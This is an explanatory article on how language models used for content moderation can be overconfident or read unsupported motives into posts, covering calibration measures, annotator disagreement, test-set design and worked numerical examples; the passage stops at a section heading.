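# Overconfidence and overinterpretation in language models' judgements of sensitive social content

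## The two errors and how they differ

Overconfidence and overinterpretation are two errors that language models make when judging whether a post is hateful or threatening, whether it shows distress, or what its author meant. An overconfident model assigns its judgements more confidence than their accuracy justifies. An overinterpreting model asserts a meaning, motive or intent that the text and its context do not support over the alternatives. Both errors matter most in content moderation, because platforms increasingly use language models to decide which posts break their rules.

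### How a language model moderates

A moderation model receives a post and a rule written in ordinary prose, and returns a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, works from a public list of fourteen hazards, one of which is hate, meaning content that demeans people for characteristics such as race or national origin. As Chance and Chang point out in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), no written rule can cover every case in advance, so the model has to resolve the remaining ambiguity each time it reads a post.

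Many systems also return a reason and a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 for how sure the model is of its verdict. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had the model choose between flagging the content (option A) and leaving it alone (option B), and collected two measures of confidence. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word, and token confidence is the larger of the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" when it made the choice. Stated confidence is the model's own rating, from one to ten, of how sure it was.

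Some moderators are general-purpose models. Developers first train these on a very large body of text, then use human ratings or checkable answers to shape how they respond, a stage called post-training. Other moderators are guard models, which developers train to label content as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 gives a safe or unsafe label and a hazard category, Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability that the content breaks a rule, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no flags. None of them gives a reason for its output, so if one misreads a post, nobody can inspect how it interpreted the post.

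### How the errors come apart

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Overconfidence can only be measured over many verdicts, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong one time in twenty at 95% confidence. Hu found overconfidence in all six of the general-purpose models tested, which were open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, small by current standards.

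*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) reports a wider gap in a fast commercial classifier, pseudonymously called "System One". When the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 0.97, on average only 49% of human raters had called the comment toxic. This comparison uses the annotator share, the fraction of human labellers who gave a post a certain label, which differs from accuracy. If 55% of raters call a comment toxic, a "toxic" verdict is right by majority vote, but a probability of 0.97 still badly overstates how clear the case was.

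A reader can identify overinterpretation in a single answer by checking whether the post supports each claim. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of models answering questions about documents, found few invented facts or numbers. Instead, the models added claims about a document's purpose, its audience or a speaker's intentions that had no basis in the text. The study classifies this as overconfidence, and the literature often conflates the two ideas. They are worth distinguishing because a cautiously worded answer can still invent a motive.

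For example, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave 24 ambiguous social situations to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Google's Gemini Flash in March 2025. When a prompt described a student who suspected that a teacher had a low opinion of them, Claude replied that the student was "probably reading too much into it" and offered another account of "what might really be going on". Claude hedged both claims, and the confidence it expressed might even be accurate over many such answers, but nothing in the prompt favoured its account over the student's.

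Yuan and colleagues judged that 63 of the 72 answers hedged in this way but were still organised around one favoured reading, and that only nine kept the ambiguity open. One author coded the answers by a strict test, failing any that gave advice presupposing a particular reading. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder problem across 604 ambiguous episodes and eight other models. First answers were mostly tentative, with high-certainty wording at about 5%, but the opening prompt asked for a numbered list of plausible explanations, which more or less invites several readings. The models became more certain when the scripted user kept asking about the same event without supplying new evidence.

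A model can also make the opposite error and hold a literal reading too firmly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used 500 memes to test four small or older models that read both images and text. One meme mocked a child with cancer. All four models classed it as non-hateful, and one of them, LLaVA-7B, called it a harmless joke. The models took the words literally and treated that reading as settled. The prompt did not ask for a confidence score, so their firmness shows only in their wording. A model that gave such readings a confidence of 0.95 and was wrong a third of the time would be overconfident, even though it had not attributed a hidden motive to anyone.

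A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the same study, LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but cited a phrase that doesn't appear in the image. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme but cited the neutral caption format instead of the words that made it racist. Both cases count as successes in measures of accuracy and calibration, which consider whether the verdict was right but not the reasons given for it.

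A sound reason also doesn't guarantee a verdict consistent with it. *SMARTER* (2025) reports a case in which a Llama model explained that a post attacked gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then labelled it "Normal". Chance and Chang found a subtler mismatch when they tested models on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted community use among themselves with pride or affection. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models used the definitions' vocabulary throughout their reasons whichever label they chose, but the verdicts improved for some models and got worse for others. A reason that repeats a rule's wording is therefore weak evidence that the model used the rule to reach its verdict.

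### Two other uses of the word

In literary theory, "overinterpretation" is associated with Umberto Eco, the Italian semiotician and novelist. Eco (1990), in *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*, argued that a text can support many readings but not every reading, and that one can recognise a bad reading without knowing the best one. He described a paranoiac reader who notices "while" and "crocodile" in the same sentence and begins to wonder what secret motive brought them together. For Eco, a detail counts as a clue only if it has no simpler explanation, points to one cause or a small class of causes, and fits the other evidence. A common newspaper at a crime scene fails the second condition because a million suspects could have left it, while a unique jewel meets it by pointing to its owner.

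Those conditions apply rather well to posts. Eco also thought that an author's actual intention was very hard to discover and often irrelevant to the meaning of a text. That view does not carry over, because a moderator who has to decide whether someone is making a threat must consider intention.

Machine-vision researchers use "overinterpretation" differently. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the word for a classifier that reaches a high-confidence decision without any feature that is meaningful to people. They masked 95% of the pixels in small photographs from a standard ten-class benchmark. Classifiers sorted the masked images about as accurately as the full ones, and with slightly more confidence. Four people who tried the same task got about 19% right. The remaining pixels carried real statistical patterns,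 since new classifiers trained on them alone did nearly as well on unseen images. This definition requires high confidence, and the classifier outputs only the name of a class. A language model that overinterprets a post makes an intelligible but unsupported claim about a person, at any level of confidence.

### One post, several readings

Suppose a model receives only this invented post: "They're moving in on our street again. We all know what happens next."

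| Who "they" are | What happens next | Context that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers of a certain origin or faith | The street goes downhill, in the author's prejudiced view | Earlier posts that name the group; news of a family or hostel arriving |
| The same newcomers | The neighbours drive them out, which makes the post a veiled threat | Past attacks on the street; replies that fix a time or an address |
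| A gang that has attacked the author's family before | Another attack, which makes the post an expression of fear | Who the author is; reports of earlier incidents |
| Property developers | Evictions and higher rents | A planning notice or a link to a listing |
| Gulls | Noise and stolen food | An attached photograph |
| Whoever a neighbour has been complaining about | Nothing: the author is quoting the neighbour in order to condemn the remark | The post above; the author's next line |

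"Again" implies that this has happened before, and "we all know" assumes that readers share the memory. "Moving in on" usually means closing in, so a model that takes it to mean taking up residence is already relying on a less common meaning. Many people will think of the first reading in the table because "they" next to "our street" sounds familiar. That familiarity is some evidence of how people tend to use such phrases, but it is weak evidence about this author and hardly counts as a clue under Eco's second condition.

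The answer "the author is expressing hatred of immigrants" overinterprets the post, whether the model's confidence is 0.55 or 0.95. The answer "no explicit threat" at 0.99 confidence attributes no motive to anyone, but it is overconfident if such answers are wrong more than one time in a hundred. Yuan and colleagues recommend that systems separate observation from inference. Here that would mean reporting that the author expects something familiar to follow the return of an unnamed "they", and then listing who "they" might be. The quoting case is a known source of error. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services repeatedly flag denunciations wrongly when they repeat the hateful words, and miss hate expressed through jokes and sarcasm.

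### Four sources of uncertainty

The most obvious reason a model should be unsure about this post is **missing context**. The thread, the photograph or the author's history would remove most of the doubt, if they were available. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes a real case in which Perspective API, an older automated toxicity scorer, gave a high attack score to a tweet that reads differently once you know its author was paraphrasing a song by the rapper Noname.

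Now suppose the thread shows that "they" are refugees. A rule against attacking people for their origin may still leave unclear whether a dark hint counts as an attack. This is **an unclear rule**, and whoever owns it has to decide, because more facts about the post will not settle the question. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the same moderation policy, from the social network Bluesky. Where their verdicts differed, the models tended to cite different parts of the policy, and when one labelled content rude, the other often considered it safe. Some of this disagreement may come from the models themselves, but a policy that supports both answers allows it.

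People who know all the facts and accept the same rule can still differ over how menacing the words are. More information does not remove this **real disagreement among readers**, and can even increase it. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderators, notes that such disagreement is often inherent in the material. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the toxicity of comments and measured each rater's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between raters. Adding context reduced individual uncertainty by 25.7% in the most ambiguous tenth of comments. But when every comment got extra context, disagreement rose by 3.5%, presumably because some raters now saw clearly what they disagreed about. Guidelines that came out of discussion among raters cut disagreement by 11.2% in the most disputed tenth, so some of the apparent difference in views was probably due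 to an unclear rule.

The last source of uncertainty is a **gap in the model's knowledge**. The missing knowledge exists, and ordinary readers may have it. Perspective API also gave a high attack score to a post that used a homophobic slur in its British sense of "cigarette", a meaning the queer annotators recognised at once. Better training or a line of explanation in the prompt would remove this kind of uncertainty.

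A single confidence score does not show which of these is present, and it may not reflect them at all. Yadav found almost no correlation (−0.04) between System One's confidence and how much human raters disagreed. The classifier often gave its highest confidence scores to sarcastic and coded comments, on which people disagreed.

### What the errors cost

Overconfidence means that a harmless post is removed without human review, because the platform takes a high score as a sign that no person needs to check it. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur in Chance and Chang's test as harmful, although its makers built it to screen conversations with chatbots, not free-standing posts. Overinterpretation adds an accusation against the writer. The person who wrote the street post, which was about gulls, could lose the post and also be recorded as a racist.

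When a model confidently misses a harmful post, the post's target suffers. In Hu's tests, the model OLMo-2-7B failed to flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. If a verdict like that has a high confidence score, a reviewer is unlikely to see it. Invented motives can also hurt targets, because a model can make up an innocent explanation for a threat as easily as a hostile one for a complaint.

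When a model is overconfident, a platform can't rely on its confidence thresholds. Yadav treats moderation as a choice between leaving a post up, removing it and sending it to a human reviewer, each with its own expected cost. Inflated confidence makes the expected cost of the two automatic options look lower than it is. Unsupported reasons do their damage later, when an author appeals and a reviewer starts from the model's explanation. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports that annotators found its system's explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic the text was.

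## Deciding what counts as a correct judgement when people disagree

Measuring overconfidence requires deciding which judgements were correct, and when readers disagree, that decision largely determines the result. Suppose a model calls many posts offensive at 0.95 confidence, and three out of five readers find each post offensive. The model is well calibrated if correctness is defined by a written rule that covers 95% of the posts, but far overconfident if its confidence is meant to be the fraction of readers who would agree, which is only 60%.

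### Three standards

For enforcement, the natural standard is the policy label, which is the decision someone reaches by applying a written rule correctly. Two people who post the same sentence should get the same decision, whoever reviews it. An appeal then depends on whether the rule covers the post, not on how many people disliked it.

The share of annotators who choose a label suits questions about an audience, such as how many users would find a post toxic or would object if the platform left it up. The correct answer to these questions is a fraction, so a model that predicts 0.6 when 60% of people object is correct, even though it has not sided with either group.

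Some judgements need knowledge that most readers lack, such as whether a message signals a risk of suicide. The standard is then an expert panel's verdict, and reports should name the panel because another might decide differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement scored only 0.09 to 0.30 on a reliability scale where 0.40 is usually the lowest acceptable score, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreements to different clinical philosophies: one psychiatrist put safety first, one put keeping the person engaged first, and one gave more weight to culture. The psychiatrists rated replies rather than posts, so the figures do not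 apply directly to judgements of posts. Still, averaging the ratings of such a panel can produce a verdict that none of its members holds.

### Applying a rule and giving an opinion

The wording of the question determines which standard of correctness a set of labels can support. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labelling "prescriptive" when people apply a rule and "descriptive" when they give their own view. To compare the two, the researchers randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

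| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| A question about meeting the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinion, presumably because they relied on opinion in cases the definition didn't cover.

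Disagreement between annotators therefore means different things in the two kinds of data. When annotators follow detailed guidelines, it means that someone made a mistake or that the rule has a gap, and the rule's owner can fix either. When annotators give their own opinions, it may reflect a real difference in belief or just carelessness, and the labels alone don't show which. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets fall in between, because their labels neither capture the range of opinion properly nor follow a single rule.

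Labellers also tend to disagree where a policy most needs a clear line. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a public collection of posts that labellers sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. In that collection, 42.6% of the disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". A platform that removes hateful posts but allows offensive ones has to draw its line between those two categories, and labels decided by majority vote don't show where labellers disagreed about it.

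Clearer rules help models as well as people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three trained coders (themselves, all doctoral students) apply the same coding rules to texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Disagreements arose on the same texts for models and people, and clarifying a vague rule raised agreement for both. The study covered political texts rather than abusive posts, but its result weakens the common assumption in testing that a single reviewer is right whenever a capable model disagrees with them over a policy label.

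### Twelve models on disputed tweets

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, ran the most direct test of how language models handle posts that people disagree about. They used 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter, each labelled by five Americans. They tested six closed models (four from OpenAI, plus Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) and six open ones (versions of Llama, Qwen and Mixtral), all from 2024 or earlier. In the prompt, they defined offensive language and told the model to answer only "yes" or "no".

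The table shows how often the models matched the majority of the five labellers, and how often an average labeller did. The average labeller's rate follows from how the five split. When they split three to two on a tweet, three of the five match the majority.

| Split among labellers | Tweets | Average labeller | Closed models | Open models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4,535 | 100% | 88% | 86% | 94% |
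| 4–1 | 3,156 | 80% | 72% | 69% | 81% |
| 3–2 | 3,062 | 60% | 57% | 56% | 60% |

Lu and colleagues interpret the fall from 88% to 57% as a failure to resolve subjective cases, but the labeller column suggests a milder reading. The closed models trail the average labeller by 12 points on unanimous tweets but by only 3 on the most disputed ones, and GPT-4o matches the average labeller on both kinds of split. The comparison slightly favours the labellers, since each one's own vote counts towards the majority. Most of the fall comes from using the majority label as the standard, because that label becomes nearly arbitrary when one changed vote would reverse it. The fall is not specific to language models. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) notes that the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of earlier classifiers dropped from about 0.91 to 0.62 on the same tweets, and reproduces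 the trend with several models.

More worryingly, the models tended to mistake harmless tweets for offensive ones. On tweets that a bare majority had called non-offensive, accuracy fell to 46%, so the models flagged more than half of them. At every level of agreement, they were better at recognising offensive tweets than harmless ones. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to relabel 7,838 machine-written samples that already had human labels, and the disagreements leaned the same way. Of the 1,066 mismatches, 748 were samples that people had called non-hateful and the model called hateful, while 270 were the reverse.

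### What the squared errors show

Lu and colleagues measured confidence with a form of sampling agreement. They ran each tweet once at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and averaged the five verdicts, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. They then squared the difference between this average and the annotator share. The test covered eleven models and left out OpenAI's o1 because it did not allow a change of temperature.

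Take a tweet that three of five labellers called offensive, so that the share is 0.6:

- A model that always answers 0.5 has an error of (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01.
- A model that says "offensive" in all five runs has an error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
- A model that says "not offensive" in all five runs has an error of (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

GPT-4o averaged 0.19 on the three-to-two tweets, the best score of the eleven. If it had given the same verdict on each tweet in every run, with its 60% accuracy, it would have scored 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, so its verdicts must have varied between runs on some tweets. The same calculation for Gemini 1.5 gives 0.25, which matches its actual score, so its verdicts hardly varied.

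These numbers also show a weakness in the measure. A model that matched the majority on every disputed tweet with full confidence would score 0.16, sixteen times worse than one that ignored the text and always answered 0.5. Across all 10,753 tweets, the constant 0.5 would score about 0.135, better than nine of the eleven models. This is partly because the models perform poorly and partly because of how the tweets were selected. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues built the collection in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) by first running five classifiers over a large pool of tweets. The classifiers were unanimous on about 92% of the pool, but the researchers drew only a third of their sample from that part because they wanted disputed tweets. An ordinary stream of tweets would probably contain far fewer disputed ones, so a constant 0.5 would do badly there.

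### Does the test show overconfidence?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident because they treat ambiguous tweets as clear-cut. But the models were asked whether a tweet is offensive under a definition, not how many people would say so. A careful reviewer who reads the same tweet five times under the same definition will usually give the same answer each time, and this consistency does not imply that the reviewer expects everyone to agree.

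Steady verdicts are also only one sign of confidence. A model can put a probability of 0.55 on "yes" and still answer "yes" in most runs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they left other measures, such as token confidence, for later work. Evidence suggests that repeated runs miss some of what models can predict about disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They either asked a model what percentage of labellers would choose a label, or sampled ten answers to the question of which label people would most likely choose. Across 120 matched comparisons, asking for the percentage matched human shares better more than 90% of the time. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority's verdict.

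A three-to-two split in Leonardelli and colleagues' labels could reflect real disagreement, a loose rule or missing context. Leonardelli and colleagues asked people "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?", but also told them to set aside their own opinions and gave them a short definition. Röttger's third group received very similar instructions, and its members agreed no better than people who gave their personal opinion. Lu and colleagues report a later manual review of 2,570 disputed tweets from the collection, which classified only 12 as noise, 1,063 as sensitive topics that provoke ambiguity, and 334 as missing context.

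The results still support the narrower conclusion that using sampling agreement from these models as a confidence score gives an overconfident score on disputed posts, judged by the majority vote. Even on tweets where annotators split three to two, the models' answers were largely consistent from run to run, with a kappa above 0.75, but matched the majority less than 60% of the time on average. The experiment did not test whether the models could have predicted the dispute.

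### Why the majority vote may be the wrong target

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, go further and argue that the majority vote should not be the standard at all when people really disagree. They imagine a perfect predictor of human opinion, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 when 60% of people say yes. Its more probable answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence on such items is only 60%. An ordinary calibration measure records this gap as a 40-point error. To remove the error, the predictor would have to give "yes" a probability of 1.0, which would misstate what people think.

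On a collection in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, the perfect predictor, which reported human opinion exactly, had an average calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older classifier with 74% accuracy, had an error of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated.

The paradox disappears if "correct" means agreement with one labeller picked at random. A prediction of 0.6 then comes true 60% of the time. Baan and colleagues propose essentially this standard, comparing the predicted share with the actual share for each item. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition that included the tweets Lu's team used, likewise ranked systems mainly by how closely they matched the full spread of labels.

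### Measuring the fit to human disagreement

Two measures of this fit are common, and Ni and colleagues recommend reporting both. Here, *p* is the actual annotator share for a post and *q* is the share the model predicts.

The **distance** is the average of |*p* − *q*| over all posts. Lower is better.

The **variance correlation** is the correlation, across posts, between *p*(1 − *p*) for the labellers and *q*(1 − *q*) for the model. The labellers' value is 0 when they are unanimous and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. A correlation near 1 means that the model's *q* is closest to 0.5 on the posts that divide people most.

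A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Here are four invented posts with twenty labellers each:

| | Actual share calling it offensive | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Post 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Post 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Post 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Distance | | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Variance correlation | | 1.00 | −0.94 |

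Model A ranks the posts perfectly by how disputed they are but gets the majority view wrong on every one. Model B's estimates are close on every post and always match the majority, but its most decisive estimate is for the post that divides people most. A platform would prefer A's numbers for choosing which posts to send to several reviewers, and B's for estimating how many users a post offends.

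On real data, models predict how much people disagree only moderately well at best. In tests by Ni and colleagues on posts from the social network Gab, the best prompted model reached a correlation of 0.46 between the predicted and actual variance in people's judgements. Models post-trained on checkable answers did worse than others on the posts that divided people most.

### A platform still has to apply one rule

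Despite the argument against majority votes, platforms need a single label for each post, because they must either keep it or remove it. Röttger and colleagues make this point for social media companies, which work from long, specific policies and need labels that follow them. If a policy bans a phrase and a post contains it, the correct label under that policy is "violation", even if 40% of readers don't object to the post. A model that assigns this label with 0.99 confidence is not overconfident.

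Each side is right about a different number. Ni and colleagues treat calibration and the prediction of disagreement as separate abilities, so the same score can be sound for one purpose and badly wrong for the other. A moderation system can usefully report both the probability that the rule covers the post and the share of readers likely to agree. It should not take a majority vote of unguided opinions and call the result a policy label. That practice is common, and the objection from Baan's team applies to it in full.

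The reply depends on competent people reaching the same verdict when they apply the same rule, and moderation records show how far that holds. *The Gray Area* uses five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove a post or comment. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues call a case disputed when at least two moderators took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases account for 13.5% of all actions.

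Much of this disagreement is people correcting crude software. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last. Usually, a keyword filter removed content and a moderator reversed the removal. One filter took down a comment about education because it matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". How often people overruled other people is less clear, because the counts are hard to reconcile. Cases with only human moderators account for 54% of the disputed actions, but only 8% of the disputed sequences start with one human and end with another. Very roughly, these counts suggest that disputes between people make up 1% to 7% of the log.

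Those disputes are still informative, because these moderators know their community and its rules. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and suicide appeared almost only in disputed cases. Moderators have to judge someone's intent in both kinds of case. When one moderator reversed another, the second had on average 51 days more experience, which is little reason to treat the later verdict as correct.

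The study nonetheless takes the last action as the truth when it tests six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. The models received the community's rules and the comment, but not the surrounding thread. Llama 70B, the best of them, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes between humans, on a measure where guessing would give about 0.5. So it could predict almost nothing about who would prevail in a dispute from the comment and the rules. The model's limitations probably explain part of this, but part must come from using a standard that depends on who acted last. The communities had opted in to public logging and were mostly political, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

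### Building a test set that keeps individual labels

A test set can serve more than one standard if it preserves each person's rating. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is a good model. It contains ratings of about 4,500 comments by 4,309 people in 21 countries, with at least 24 people rating each comment. This example and the studies above suggest the following procedure.

1. **Choose the standard, then write the question.** For policy labels, give reviewers the full guidelines and ask whether the post breaks the rule. For annotator shares, ask people for their own view. Use separate groups if you need both, since anyone who has just studied the rule may find it hard to set aside.

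2. **Sample in two parts.** Draw one part at random from the real stream, so that prevalence and overall accuracy mean something. Draw the other from posts likely to cause disputes. Disagreement among several models is a workable guide: the agreement of the five classifiers that Leonardelli's team used had a correlation of 0.51 with agreement among people. Record which part each post came from.

3. **Show people what the model will see.** Leonardelli and colleagues found that many three-to-two splits involved tweets that point to something missing, such as a remark about throwing "this clowns bike off the bridge". If the model gets the thread, the labellers should too. A second round with added context shows how much of the disagreement was only missing information.

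4. **Recruit enough labellers.** If exactly half of all readers would object to a post, a group of five will still split four to one or be unanimous in 37.5% of cases. The typical sampling error of the share is then 0.22 with five labellers, 0.11 with twenty and 0.05 with a hundred. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) puts the best number at 9 to 20 per item for one toxicity dataset and 40 to 100 for another dataset, depending on how the analysis treats differences between raters. A policy label needs fewer people, provided they are well trained and someone settles the splits.

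5. **Check attention without punishing dissent.** Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly harmless comments into each person's forty and dropped anyone who failed one. Checks like this should use only items that no reasonable person would dispute. Otherwise they remove exactly the minority views that the test set exists to record.

6. **Let people decline to judge.** The same study offered the answer "I do not understand this message". Women and people over 50 chose it more often, as did people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, so discarding those answers thins out some groups more than others. Reviewers who apply a policy also need "not enough context" and "the rule does not settle this".

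7. **Send split policy labels to the rule's owner.** The owner decides the case, writes down why and amends the rule if it was unclear. Reviewers then relabel similar posts under the new wording. Keep the original votes, because they show which cases were hard before anyone ruled on them.

8. **Store every label separately.** Each one should carry an anonymous code for the labeller, the exact question and the version of the guidelines. Anyone can compute a majority from individual votes later, but nobody can recover the votes from a majority. Leonardelli's team left the labeller codes out of its public release to prevent profiling, which is a sensible precaution for sensitive topics.

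9. **Report each result against its standard.** Give accuracy and calibration against the policy label, and distance and variance correlation against the annotator share. Break both down by level of agreement, with the random part of the sample kept apart from the part chosen for its disputes.

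## Measuring overconfidence

Measuring overconfidence requires a test set with known correct verdicts, a confidence score for each of the model's verdicts, and a rule for comparing the scores with the outcomes. Testers can choose among several scores and rules, which can give different results. For example, a model that looks nearly calibrated by its stated confidence can look badly overconfident by the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

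### Three ways to get a confidence score

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares the usual methods of estimating confidence on four sets of texts. The figures below, from the same paper, show how much compute each method uses with the open model Qwen3-32B, as a multiple of the compute needed to ask for the label alone.

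| Score | How to compute it | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Read the probabilities of the possible answer words and take the chosen word's share | Token probabilities | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number along with its verdict | None beyond the answer | 1.7 |
| Sampling agreement | Run the same post several times and take the share of runs that gave the commonest verdict | None beyond the answers | 4.0 (four runs) |

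Hu calculates **token confidence** by rescaling the probabilities a model gives the two possible answers so that they sum to 1. If a model gives "A" (flag) a probability of 0.72 and "B" (leave up) 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, "A" has a token confidence of 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Companies often withhold these probabilities. Hu could read them for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini but not for the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

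The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the prompt before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The answers' average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The effect on calibration was much smaller for four of the five models when they picked a letter from a list, as moderation models often do. Even so, a confidence threshold set under one prompt may be unreliable under another.

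Asking models for their reasoning can also change their confidence scores. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), moderation models became more confident and less well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning step by step.

**Stated confidence** works with any model, but models tend to repeat a few round numbers. On a standard sentiment test, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, round somewhat less. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 61.1% of reasoning models' scores were multiples of five, against 91.4% for other chat models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether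 they were right or wrong.

When a model repeats the same few confidence scores, a platform has few thresholds to choose from. Qwen3-32B reached 97.9% accuracy on the sentiment test when it left out its least confident 23.6% of cases. To pass 98%, it had to leave out 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead read the probability of every digit the model could have written and averaged over them. This produced 630 distinct scores instead of eight, and the model passed 98% after leaving out 28.1% of cases. The method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used where a company hides them.

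**Sampling agreement** is also coarse. With five runs and two possible verdicts, it can only be 3/5, 4/5 or 5/5. It measures only stability, and the models Lu and colleagues tested were stable even on disputed tweets where they often missed the majority label.

The tone of an answer is a poor substitute for any of these scores. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the subject of the question removed. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full questions, and only slightly more, 27.3%, when the subject was missing and they were in effect guessing.

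### Calibration error, worked through

The usual measure is **expected calibration error**, called calibration error here. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts.

Suppose a model has judged 100 posts:

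| Confidence | Posts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The calibration error is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. This is an average, and the error is larger on the 60 posts that a platform would be most likely to handle without human review, where confidence is 0.20 too high.

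The measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 30 of the 40 less confident verdicts had been correct, the model would have been underconfident on them by 0.05, and the total would still be 0.14. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, with its sign. That gap is +0.14 in the original example and +0.10 in the altered one. The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins, and small samples push it upwards, which is why Hu pools all the benchmarks before computing it.

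Nor does the total show which posts the model gets wrong. Suppose half of the 100 posts are harmful and the same verdicts divide like this:

| | At 0.95 | At 0.70 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful posts | 30 of 30 correct | 16 of 20 correct | 0.07 |
| 50 harmless posts | 15 of 30 correct | 10 of 20 correct | 0.35 |

The miss rate, the share of harmful posts that the model fails to flag, is 8%. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags, is 50%. The model assigns 0.95 confidence to most of these false alarms.

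**Calibration error by class**, the last column, groups posts by the right answer, which the model doesn't have when it gives its confidence score. Suppose a model flags 60 posts at 0.75 confidence, 45 of them harmful, and clears 40 posts at 0.875, 35 of them harmless. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly for both flags and clearances, but its calibration error is 0.31 on the harmful posts and 0.31 on the harmless ones. The figure by class mostly reflects where the errors fall, so it can be interpreted only alongside the false alarm and miss rates. A platform that wants to know how far to trust a flag should compute calibration error separately for flags and for clearances, which gives zero for both in this example.

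### The Brier score and measures of ranking

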